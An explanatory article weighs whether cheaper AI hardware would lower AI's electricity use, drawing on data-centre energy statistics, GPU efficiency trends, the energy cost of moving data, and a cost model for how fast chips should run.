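# Would cheaper AI hardware reduce the energy use of AI computing?

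## What would it mean for cheaper AI hardware to lower energy use?

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, most of them in data centres. Each new generation of chips does more arithmetic for a given price, and usually more for a given amount of electricity. Whether AI's total electricity use falls as a result depends on how much more computing people do. A household's lighting bill falls when it switches to more efficient bulbs because it rarely buys many more lamps, but a company that can suddenly afford twice as much computing may well buy it and run it day and night.

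The energy used per AI task has recently fallen while total use has risen. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimated in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But the electricity use of data centres built for AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025.

### Power, energy and operations

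Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1,000-watt chip that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. National statistics are in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours, while companies usually describe a planned data centre by its power in gigawatts. A data centre that draws a steady one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

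An operation is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. In AI it is usually a floating-point operation, or FLOP, at a stated precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy, so comparing two chips at different precisions can make one look much more efficient than it is. Accelerators are chips specialised for this arithmetic. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

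Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a large amount of data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Companies rarely publish how much energy each uses, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) says inference probably uses more, because even a big training run is a small share of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a large model, used about 0.31 TWh, roughly 0.2 per cent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

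Energy use is better measured per operation than per task, because tasks vary widely in how much energy they need. A short text query takes a fraction of a watt-hour. A request that sets an AI agent to reason through a problem in many steps takes about 50 watt-hours on the GPUs alone, according to an IEA estimate quoted by Our World in Data. If users switch from short queries to agent requests, the energy per request can rise a hundredfold with no change in the chips.

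### The energy identity

The electricity that AI computing uses is the product of three quantities:

**total energy = operations performed × energy per operation × PUE**

A chip's energy use is, by definition, the energy it spends per operation times the number of operations it performs. Dividing the chip's power by its operations per second gives the joules it spends on each operation (a joule is one watt for one second). Multiplying this by the number of operations gives the chip's power times its running time, which is what an electricity meter records.

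Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling, power conversion and lighting use half a unit of electricity for every unit the computers use. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across facilities, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. PUE cannot go below 1, so an operator at 1.36 who eliminated all overhead would save only about a quarter of the site's electricity. The other two quantities can change by much larger factors, so whether cheaper hardware lowers energy use depends mostly on them.

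If energy per operation halves and PUE stays the same, total energy falls only if the number of operations less than doubles. If operations double, total energy does not change, and if they triple, it rises by half. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the part of an expected saving that is lost to extra use, and its size determines which of these cases applies.

Energy per operation has to be an average over everything in the data centre that the computing requires, and a chip's specification sheet covers only some of that. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that answer prompts to Google's Gemini assistant. Working accelerators used 58 per cent of the energy, host processors and memory 25 per cent, machines standing idle in reserve 10 per cent, and building overhead 8 per cent. The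 median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours on this full count, against 0.10 on the narrower count common in earlier research, which covers mainly busy accelerators. With Google's split, halving the energy accelerators need for the same work would cut the energy of a prompt by about 30 per cent, if the host machines and the idle reserve used as much as before.

The same researchers found that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which they credit to software efficiency. Software can reduce the energy per prompt by using fewer operations, even if the energy per operation stays the same, so the drop doesn't mean that chips became 33 times better.

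### Three changes that go by the name of "cheaper"

People who say that AI hardware is getting cheaper may mean that the same chip now sells for less. They may mean that a new chip performs more operations for each dollar of its price. Often they also have in mind a new chip that performs more operations for each joule, which is a statement about electricity and only by association about money. Invented round numbers keep the three apart:

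| | Price | Operations per second | Power | Operations per second per dollar | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip | $20,000 | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 W | 50 billion | 1 picojoule |
| Same chip at half the price | $10,000 | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 W | 100 billion | 1 picojoule |
| New chip with more operations per dollar | $20,000 | 2,000 trillion | 2,000 W | 100 billion | 1 picojoule |
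| New chip with more operations per joule | $40,000 | 2,000 trillion | 1,000 W | 50 billion | 0.5 picojoules |

(A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.) Only the chip in the last row changes the energy used per operation, and in this example its buyer gets no more computing per dollar of hardware than before. The price cut in the second row leaves the chip physically identical, so it draws 1,000 watts whether its owner paid $20,000 or nothing.

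A lower price affects energy use only through what buyers do. The obvious response is to buy more chips and perform more operations, which raises total energy use. But if modern chips become cheap enough, operators may retire old, inefficient ones sooner, which lowers the average energy per operation across all their machines. That saving depends on the modern chips already being more efficient and on operators switching the old ones off. When computing is in short supply, they may prefer to run both.

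New hardware tends to deliver both more operations per dollar and more operations per joule, which is presumably why people confuse the two in conversation. Neither measure is defined in terms of the other, so how closely they rise together is an empirical question.

### What Moore's law covers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, doubles about every two years. It describes only the number of transistors, though people often use it to mean that computers also become cheaper and more energy-efficient on a fixed schedule.

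Gordon Moore's original forecast, made when he ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, was partly about cost. A chip with very few components wastes its package, and a chip with too many is likely to have a fatal defect, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50, noted that it had been doubling roughly every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, and Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, named it a law. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) describes a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

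So Moore's law is relevant to the cost of making a transistor, but the price of an accelerator also depends on how scarce accelerators are and how much profit the seller can take. The law doesn't cover power use. Moore addressed heat with a separate argument that smaller components would let a chip run faster for the same power per unit of area. That relationship held for decades but broke down in the mid-2000s, while transistor counts kept rising. Anyone who cites Moore's law as a reason to expect lower electricity use is therefore relying on a relationship that no longer holds.

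### How much electricity data centres use now

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts and about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Their use rose 17 per cent in a year, while world electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centre use had grown more slowly over the five years to 2024, by an average of 12 per cent a year, according to figures in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

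Data centres also run email, video streaming, online banking and the rest of the internet. AI-focused centres used 155 of the 485 TWh, or about a third, according to Our World in Data, which uses IEA data. Their electricity use grew by 50 per cent, which implies an increase of roughly 50 TWh in the year. All other data centres added about 20 TWh, so AI-focused centres accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

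AI-focused centres are dedicated to running AI models, but AI also runs in ordinary data centres, so the 155 TWh figure is best treated as an approximation of AI's electricity use.

The IEA's total is also a modelled number. Ritchie explains in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the IEA calculates it from server shipments and the power each server draws, not from what the servers do. She then makes an estimate from usage. Ten billion chatbot queries a day, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 per cent of the AI-focused total. Training runs do not obviously account for the rest. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI running in the background of other services, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, but companies do not publish the breakdown needed to confirm this. Outsiders can estimate total energy, the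 product in the energy identity, tolerably well, but they have no comparable count of the operations behind it.

Other estimates of the total are much higher. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) puts data centres' electricity use at 788 TWh in 2025, about 60 per cent above the IEA's figure. Our World in Data attributes most of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which only the Energy Institute's figure includes. Mining probably used between 150 and 200 TWh. Much of the rest of the gap is probably due to the Energy Institute's method, which starts from installed data-centre capacity and assumes how heavily owners use it. A modest error in that assumption changes the estimate a lot.

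Both series nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, with the IEA's rising from about 270 TWh to 485 and the Energy Institute's from about 411 to 788. The Energy Institute's series grew by about 20 per cent in 2025 alone, according to Bayern Innovativ's *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?* (2026). The upward trend is therefore fairly certain, even though the level is uncertain by a few hundred terawatt-hours. The IEA's figures serve as the baseline here because they exclude cryptocurrency and separate out the AI-focused centres.

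### Lower, level or higher

A large fall in the price of AI hardware could leave AI's electricity use below, close to, or above its 2025 level. Even keeping it level would be demanding. To do the same computing in 2025 without using more electricity than in 2024, AI-focused data centres would have needed to average a third less energy per operation than they did, on top of any efficiency improvement already made that year.

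Lower energy use could mean that future electricity use is lower than today's, or lower than it would have been had hardware stayed expensive, and these comparisons can give different answers. Suppose AI-focused centres would use 400 TWh with chips at present prices and 300 TWh with cheaper ones. Cheaper hardware would then save 100 TWh, but use would still be almost double the 2025 figure. If demand for AI slumped for unrelated reasons, electricity use could instead fall below today's level even though cheaper hardware had made it higher than it would otherwise have been.

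Total energy use is likely to rise even if AI hardware does not get cheaper. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports the IEA's latest projection of roughly 1,000 TWh a year for all data centres by 2030. A higher total in 2030 would not by itself show that cheaper chips caused the increase. The effect of price is the difference between energy use with cheaper chips and energy use without them, and only one of these can be measured.

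Energy use here means the electricity that computers and the buildings housing them use in operation. It excludes the energy used to manufacture chips, as well as cooling water and carbon emissions, which depend heavily on how the local grid generates its power. A computer running a model on someone's desk also counts, although the data-centre totals above leave it out.

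## Does hardware that costs less per operation also use less energy per operation?

New chips that cost less per operation usually use less energy per operation too. Over the past two decades, most new generations of AI accelerators have delivered more operations per dollar and per joule, because smaller transistors cost less to make and take less energy to switch. But this connection is weaker than it was in the twentieth century, and cutting the price of an existing chip lowers its cost per operation without changing its energy use per operation.

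### Why price and energy once fell together

A chip computes by switching transistors, which means charging and discharging the transistors and the wires between them. Capacitance measures how much charge a part holds at a given voltage. Charging a part of capacitance C to a voltage V and emptying it again turns a fixed amount of energy into heat:

**energy per switching cycle = C × V²**

Halving the capacitance halves the energy, but halving the voltage cuts it by three-quarters.

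In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor, its power per unit of area stays constant. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Suppose both fall to 0.7 of their old values. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34. The smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so it uses about 0.49 of the old power. It also takes up 0.7², or 0.49, of the old area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 40 per cent faster, and use the same power. Because a manufacturer's costs depend largely on the area of silicon it processes, the same shrink also roughly halved the cost of a transistor.

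Around 2005 the voltage stopped falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and lowering the voltage at which it turns on makes the leak much worse. At room temperature even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts taken off that threshold. As Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, recount, leakage grew from about 0.01 per cent of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10 per cent at a tenth of that size. (CMOS is the type of circuit that nearly all digital chips use.)

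With the voltage fixed, the same shrink reduces the energy per switch only to 0.7 times its previous value, instead of 0.34 times. If the smaller transistors also ran 1.4 times as fast, each square millimetre would give off twice as much heat. Chip makers therefore held clock speeds roughly steady. In the 2010s they adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that leaks far less current, but the voltage has still fallen only to about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 volts to drive enough current.

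In a 2010 paper, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations a computer could do per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. The improvement in computations per joule therefore slowed from 56 per cent a year to 31 per cent, or from 80-fold over a decade to about 14-fold.

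### The trend in data-centre GPUs

Koomey's data cover computers in general. The most detailed record for AI chips is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), for which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. NVIDIA has over 90 per cent of the data-centre GPU market. The researchers fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each measure.

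The researchers mainly measured the speed of operations on 16-bit numbers, long the standard format for training AI models. NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so for older GPUs they used the speed on 32-bit numbers. For GPUs from 2017 on, they counted the operations done by tensor cores, circuits built to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

| Growth per year, 2007–2025 | All GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
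|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62% | 69% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |
| Rated power | 5% | 9% |
| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | 41% | about 38% |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt | about 55% | 55% |

These rates mean that the hardware price per operation fell by about 29 per cent a year and the energy per operation by about 35 per cent. Energy fell faster because NVIDIA's launch prices rose about three times as fast as its chips' rated power.

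The price figures are less reliable than the energy figures. NVIDIA rarely publishes list prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar trend. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, so the trend somewhat understates the real gain per dollar.

A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is the heat that its cooling system must be able to remove. It is neither the chip's maximum power draw nor its average. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and AI training typically achieves between 20 and 70 per cent of a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The growth rates are therefore more reliable than any single chip's operations per joule, provided that chips have not fallen further behind their peaks over time.

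### One chip to the next

NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU, released in 2007, was rated at 171 watts. A standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and most models stayed within that limit for years. The H100 (2022) is rated at 700 watts, the B200 (2024) at 1,000 and the B300 (2025) at 1,100. AMD's competing MI355X is rated at about 1,400 watts. NVIDIA assumed 1,800 watts for Rubin, the B300's successor, in the performance comparisons in its June 2026 datasheet.

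A chip's power rises whenever its speed grows faster than its energy per operation falls, so a newer chip can have a higher power rating and still use less energy per operation. The table below divides each chip's rated power by its peak speed to get picojoules per operation.

| Chip | Approximate price | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | $30,000 | 700 W | 0.71 pJ | 0.35 pJ | – |
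| B200 (2024) | $45,000 | 1,000 W | 0.44 pJ | 0.22 pJ | 0.11 pJ |
| B300 (2025) | $55,000 | 1,100 W | 0.49 pJ | 0.24 pJ | 0.08 pJ |
| Rubin (2026) | – | 1,800 W | 0.45 pJ | 0.10 pJ | 0.05 pJ |

The H100's price is a 2023 market price quoted by Ho and colleagues, and the other two prices are inferred from Del Sozzo and colleagues' summary statistics. The B200's 4-bit speed is an estimate based on the usual doubling of speed each time the number of bits per value halves.

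The B200 costs 50 per cent more than the H100 and draws 43 per cent more power, but it does 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second. Each operation therefore costs about a third less in hardware and uses 37 per cent less energy.

How the B300 compares with the B200 depends on the precision of the arithmetic. On the MIT figures, the two chips are equally fast at 16 bits, but the B300 costs more and draws more power, so each 16-bit operation costs more in hardware and uses more energy. (Epoch AI lists the B300 as 11 per cent faster, which would make its energy per operation about equal to the B200's.) NVIDIA concentrated on improving 4-bit arithmetic, where the B300 reaches 14,000 trillion operations per second, against about 9,000 trillion for the B200. A 4-bit operation on the B300 costs about 21 per cent less in hardware and uses 29 per cent less energy.

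Rubin, which NVIDIA says is now ramping into full production, continues this trend. At 1,800 watts, it is no more efficient than the B200 on 16-bit numbers but more than twice as efficient on 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Its power rating is uncertain, however. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the new rating at 2,300 watts, at which a 16-bit operation would use more energy than on the B200. NVIDIA's planning figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site allows 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. A chip that drew 2,300 watts continuously would leave only 200 watts for that share.

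How fast efficiency seems to be improving now depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Over the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin, operations per joule grew by about 12 per cent a year at 16 bits and 36 per cent a year at 8 bits. Comparing the lowest precision each chip supports, 8 bits on the H100 and 4 bits on Rubin, gives growth of 62 per cent a year. Customers whose models need 16-bit arithmetic have therefore gained much less than those whose models can use lower precision.

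For 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations use, energy efficiency has fallen. An H100 does up to 67 trillion such operations per second on 700 watts, while Rubin's standard circuits do 33 trillion on 1,800 watts, using about five times as much energy per operation. NVIDIA's substitute is software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. Its peak of 200 trillion operations per second would bring Rubin back to about the H100's efficiency.

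### Why Epoch AI's estimates are lower

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators that researchers had used for notable AI models. On 32-bit numbers, performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years (about 26 per cent a year) and performance per dollar every 2.1 years (about 39 per cent a year). Price therefore improved faster than energy, the reverse of MIT's result. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covered only leading GPUs and TPUs and found that their energy efficiency doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40 per cent a year.

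Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers treat tensor cores. Epoch AI based its 32-bit trend on ordinary circuits alone and gave no growth rate for tensor cores, so its trend leaves out the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both in one series, on the grounds that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip and that buyers use whichever is faster. Their series also moves from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in 2016. Epoch AI puts the average speed-up from ordinary 32-bit to tensor 16-bit arithmetic at about eightfold. Spread over the 18 years of the MIT data, an eightfold jump adds about 12 per cent a year. Taking that out of MIT's 55 per cent leaves about 38 per cent, close to Epoch AI's figure for leading chips. This rough calculation suggests that the studies agree fairly well apart from the jump.

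The samples also differ. Epoch AI included chips from several makers and some consumer cards, while the MIT group included only the data-centre chips that most AI companies buy. Epoch AI also adjusted prices for inflation and, when a chip had no list price, estimated its price from cloud rental prices.

The MIT rate fairly describes the past for a buyer who has moved from 32-bit arithmetic to tensor cores. Buyers can make that move only once, so 40 per cent is a safer number for forecasts.

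### Where the gains came from

One-off changes account for part of the gain described by Huang's law, NVIDIA's best-known measure of its own progress. In a 2024 talk, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in AI performance over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of four. The second figure also relies on sparsity, in which the chip skips at least two of every four numbers because they are zero. That accounts for another factor of two, leaving a gain of about 130-fold.

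Tensor cores explain perhaps another factor of four, judging by Epoch AI's listing for the 2017 V100, which covers both kinds of circuit. They save energy by sharing the work of fetching numbers and decoding instructions across many operations. The first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four blocks of numbers in one step. This takes 64 multiplications and additions but only 32 input numbers, so the chip fetched each number once and used it four times. It also decoded one instruction instead of many.

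The remaining thirtyfold or so came from smaller and more numerous transistors, higher power and, in the B200, a second piece of silicon in the same package. Adding a second piece doubles a chip's speed but also roughly doubles its power, so energy per operation stays about the same.

The largest recent savings have come from using shorter numbers. A simple multiplier's size grows with the square of the number length, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 16-bit one. Moving a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the energy of moving a 16-bit one. But 4 bits can be halved only twice more, and models lose accuracy as their numbers get shorter. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that these reductions can continue, and they doubt that GPUs overall will keep improving at their past rate.

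NVIDIA is already turning to other methods. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers a talk in which the company described hardware in Rubin that finds near-zero values while a model is running and skips them. NVIDIA says most models need no changes to use this. The 2-in-4 pattern at best halves the arithmetic, so it is also a saving that designers can make only once.

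### The energy cost of moving data

Arithmetic uses only a small part of a chip's energy. Ho and colleagues give illustrative figures for modern hardware: about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 to send one bit across the chip, and 5 to read one bit from the memory chips beside it. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of an operation on it. Even at peak speed, the H100 uses 0.71 picojoules per operation, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

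The energy used to read memory, per operation, depends on how often the chip reuses what it reads. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip reads nearly all of the model's numbers from memory for each new piece of a word, and uses each number for just one multiplication and one addition. On the figures above, reading then takes about 40 picojoules per operation. If the chip serves 100 users together, it can use each number it reads for all of them, and the reading energy falls to 0.4 picojoules per operation, which is still more than the arithmetic uses. Operators group requests where they can, but long conversations and users who want fast replies limit the size of the groups.

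Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In the MIT data, the rate at which GPUs can read from memory grew by 23 per cent a year, while their 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 62 per cent. The researchers warn that memory may stop chips from reaching their peak speed. A chip keeps drawing power while it waits for data, so real operations per joule may well have grown more slowly than the specifications suggest.

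Faster memory can make the energy used to produce text fall by more than the energy per operation. NVIDIA says that a rack of Rubin GPUs produces up to ten times as much text per megawatt as a rack of the previous Blackwell generation. Energy per 4-bit operation only halved between the B200 and Rubin, so most of a tenfold gain must come from other improvements. Rubin reads from memory about 2.5 times as fast as the B200, by NVIDIA's latest figure, and it also benefits from faster links between GPUs and from software. The gain can be well below tenfold, because it is largest when each user gets very fast replies, a condition in which the older rack performs poorly.

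### When price and efficiency pull apart

For a given chip design, a maker or operator can often trade hardware cost against energy, usually by changing the voltage. A higher voltage lets the chip run faster but increases the energy used per operation.

NVIDIA's B100 is a lower-power version of the B200, rated at 700 watts. At 1,750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it uses 0.40 picojoules per operation. That is 10 per cent less than the B200, but the B100 also performs 22 per cent fewer operations per second, so it takes about nine B100s to match seven B200s. If chips were very cheap, an operator could sensibly buy more of them and run them slowly to save electricity. This is one way a price cut alone could lower energy per operation. While chips are expensive, though, operators have a strong incentive to run each one as fast as its cooling allows.

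Manufacturing creates a similar trade-off. Some chips need a higher voltage than others of the same design to work reliably. As Tom's Hardware points out, raising Rubin's power limit would let NVIDIA sell more of these chips without slowing them down or disabling parts of them. Each usable chip would then cost less to produce but need more electricity.

### How much further energy per operation can fall

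The best-known physical limit is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least three-billionths of a picojoule. Today's chips use far more than that minimum. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much energy just to switch reliably, and a single operation involves many transistors and wires.

Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit by adding up the energy of the transistors and the wires in an ideal chip. For the transistors, they multiplied the number of switches per operation, between 30 and 3,000, by the minimum energy of each switch. For the wires, they applied the C × V² formula to very short wires at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. After conversion to 16-bit operations, that is about 200 times as efficient as the H100.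 The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 40 times or as high as 1,000 times.

Newer chips have used some of that room for improvement since 2023. Under the same limit, the B200's energy efficiency could still improve about 130-fold at 16 bits, and Rubin's about 240-fold at 4 bits if it draws 1,800 watts. At 40 per cent a year, either gain would take around 15 years. Improvement at that rate until 2035 would be about 20-fold, well within the limit.

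The industry's plans for smaller transistors would deliver only a small part of this. In the 2022 edition of its technology road map, which Ho and colleagues use for several of their inputs, the spacing between transistors shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage is 0.6 volts, and the capacitance of a given length of wire does not fall. Putting those numbers into the wire formula gives a total gain of about 1.7-fold, or less than 4 per cent a year. Ho and colleagues call the road map pessimistic about transistor spacing, and it may be. But if it is right, nearly all further progress has to come from chips that use fewer switches for each operation and move data over shorter distances.

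There is some room for that. The same researchers estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for a 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, although part of the excess is control circuitry that any practical chip needs. Their limit also leaves out several technologies that might surpass it, including computing inside memory, sending signals as light, and reversible circuits that recover the energy of each switching event instead of losing it as heat.

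## How much of the cost of AI computing is electricity?

For a large AI data centre in the United States, electricity is about 7 per cent of the annual cost. Most of the rest is spent on chips and the equipment around them, which last only a few years. Halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost by 3 or 4 per cent.

### The annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a typical site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and run by a large American cloud company. The site uses NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 Blackwell GPUs each. It costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. In an earlier model of a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, the cost was $10.8 million per megawatt.

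The company pays for buildings and machines up front, so Epoch AI turns their prices into annual costs that cover replacement and the return investors expect. The annual cost is 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 per cent for the building, which lasts longer. Maintenance, staff, land, taxes, water and electricity are additional costs.

Epoch AI uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71 per cent of capacity and a PUE of 1.14. At those values, one kilowatt of computing equipment uses about 7,090 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $591, or 7 per cent of the $8,500 total. A simpler calculation, with one kilowatt running all year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, gives nearly the same cost (8,760 × $0.07, or about $613).

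The total is about $13 billion a year if servers and networking last three years, and $7 billion if they last seven. This difference implies that servers and networking make up at least about 70 per cent of the annual cost.

The IEA's figures are consistent with this. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh) puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years without interest, that is $8,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt each year, compared with roughly $600 for electricity.

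Rental prices provide another check on electricity's share of the cost. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a market price of $2.40 for an hour of one GPU. Even if that GPU used two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 14 cents an hour, or about 6 per cent of the rent.

### Dearer power and longer-lived equipment

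The table below changes only two of Epoch AI's inputs, the electricity price and the life of the servers and networking equipment. The middle column uses Epoch AI's standard assumption about equipment life.

| Electricity price per kWh | Three-year life | Standard life | Seven-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents (cheapest US states) | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 8.3 cents (Epoch AI's US average) | 5% | 7% | 8% |
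| 15 cents (average for EU industry) | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| 20 cents (on-site gas in the US) | 10% | 15% | 18% |

All the prices except Epoch AI's come from Spencer and Singh. They put on-site gas at 18 to 22 cents when each turbine is available 85 per cent of the time. The price is that high because the owner has to buy spare turbines to keep the power on. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* gives a similar price, 21 cents, for a site with 24,000 GPUs, but 14 cents for one with 500,000.

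*AI Greenferencing* (2025), a proposal to run AI models at wind farms, argues that power can be a significant fraction of the cost of owning even high-end GPUs. Its comparison counts servers and their running costs but not the building, includes German as well as American electricity prices, and assumes the GPUs always run at their peak. The claim is believable for the bottom right of the table, but it does not describe a new data centre on the American grid.

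The electricity bill also understates the cost of supplying a chip with power. A site that draws more watts needs more transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) (TCO means total cost of ownership) says that networking, cooling and power infrastructure often cost as much as the chips. In the IEA's central projection, energy equipment accounts for about 20 per cent of the $3.9 trillion of investment that data centres need between 2026 and 2030. That category includes power plants and grids, which data centres partly pay for through their bills, so adding the whole 20 per cent to the 7 per cent would count some costs twice. A fifth of the total is a reasonable rough figure for all the costs that rise with power use.

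### Why hardware prices matter more than power prices

If electricity is 7 per cent of the cost of AI computing, a 10 per cent cut in its price lowers the cost per operation by 0.7 per cent, while a 10 per cent cut in all the other costs lowers it by 9.3 per cent. The amount of computing people can afford therefore depends mainly on the price of hardware.

Electricity prices also have a small effect on a data centre's value to investors. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They estimated its lifetime value at about $10 billion. Doubling the electricity price would reduce that value by $441 million, or about 4%, while opening a year late would reduce it by $543 million. They built the model largely on public data and trust its comparisons more than any single figure.

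Some companies will pay two or three times the grid price for on-site gas if they expect it to get their chips running sooner, because the chips earn far more than their electricity costs. At full capacity the site would bring in nearly $200 million a month at first, while running 100 megawatts for a month at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $5 million.

Cheaper hardware also raises electricity's share of the total cost. If all other costs halved and the chips stayed the same, electricity would go from 7 to 13 per cent of the total. If the other costs fell to a quarter, it would be 23 per cent. New generations of chips do not necessarily raise the share, because they usually also use less energy per operation. At the rates of improvement in the MIT record of NVIDIA's GPUs, the share would have fallen if the electricity price had stayed constant.

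### The cheapest speed for a chip

When electricity makes up a larger share of the cost, operators have a reason to run their chips more slowly, at a lower voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to speed, the C × V² formula implies that energy per operation grows with the square of speed and power grows with the cube.

Let f be the chip's speed in operations per second, C the cost of the hardware per second of use (not the capacitance of the earlier formula), p the price of electricity, and k a constant that depends on the chip's design. Then:

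**cost per operation = C/f + p × k × f²**

The first term is hardware. A faster chip spreads the same hardware cost over more operations. The second term is electricity, which gets dearer per operation as the chip speeds up. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to f is zero:

**−C/f² + 2pkf = 0, so f³ = C/(2pk)**

At this speed the electricity term is exactly half the hardware term, so electricity is a third of the total cost.

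If C falls eightfold, the cheapest speed halves and energy per operation falls by three-quarters. The operator needs twice as many chips for the same work, but each draws an eighth as much power. The cost per operation falls only fourfold, because the operator gives up some of the hardware saving to save electricity. An eightfold rise in the electricity price, p, would also halve the cheapest speed, since that speed depends only on the ratio of C to p.

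At today's prices, however, slowing chips down doesn't save money. With electricity at 7 per cent of the cost, the cheapest speed according to the formula is almost 1.9 times the current speed. Chips would overheat or make errors at that speed, so the cheapest option is to run them at their limit.

The hardware cost C has to fall by a factor of 0.93/(2 × 0.07), or about 6.6, before the cheapest speed drops to the limit. Until then, cheaper hardware does not change the energy used per operation.

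| Fall in hardware cost C | Best speed (share of limit) | Energy per operation | Cost per operation | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 2-fold | 100% | 100% | 54% | 13% |
| 6.6-fold | 100% | 100% | 21% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 87% | 76% | 16% | 33% |
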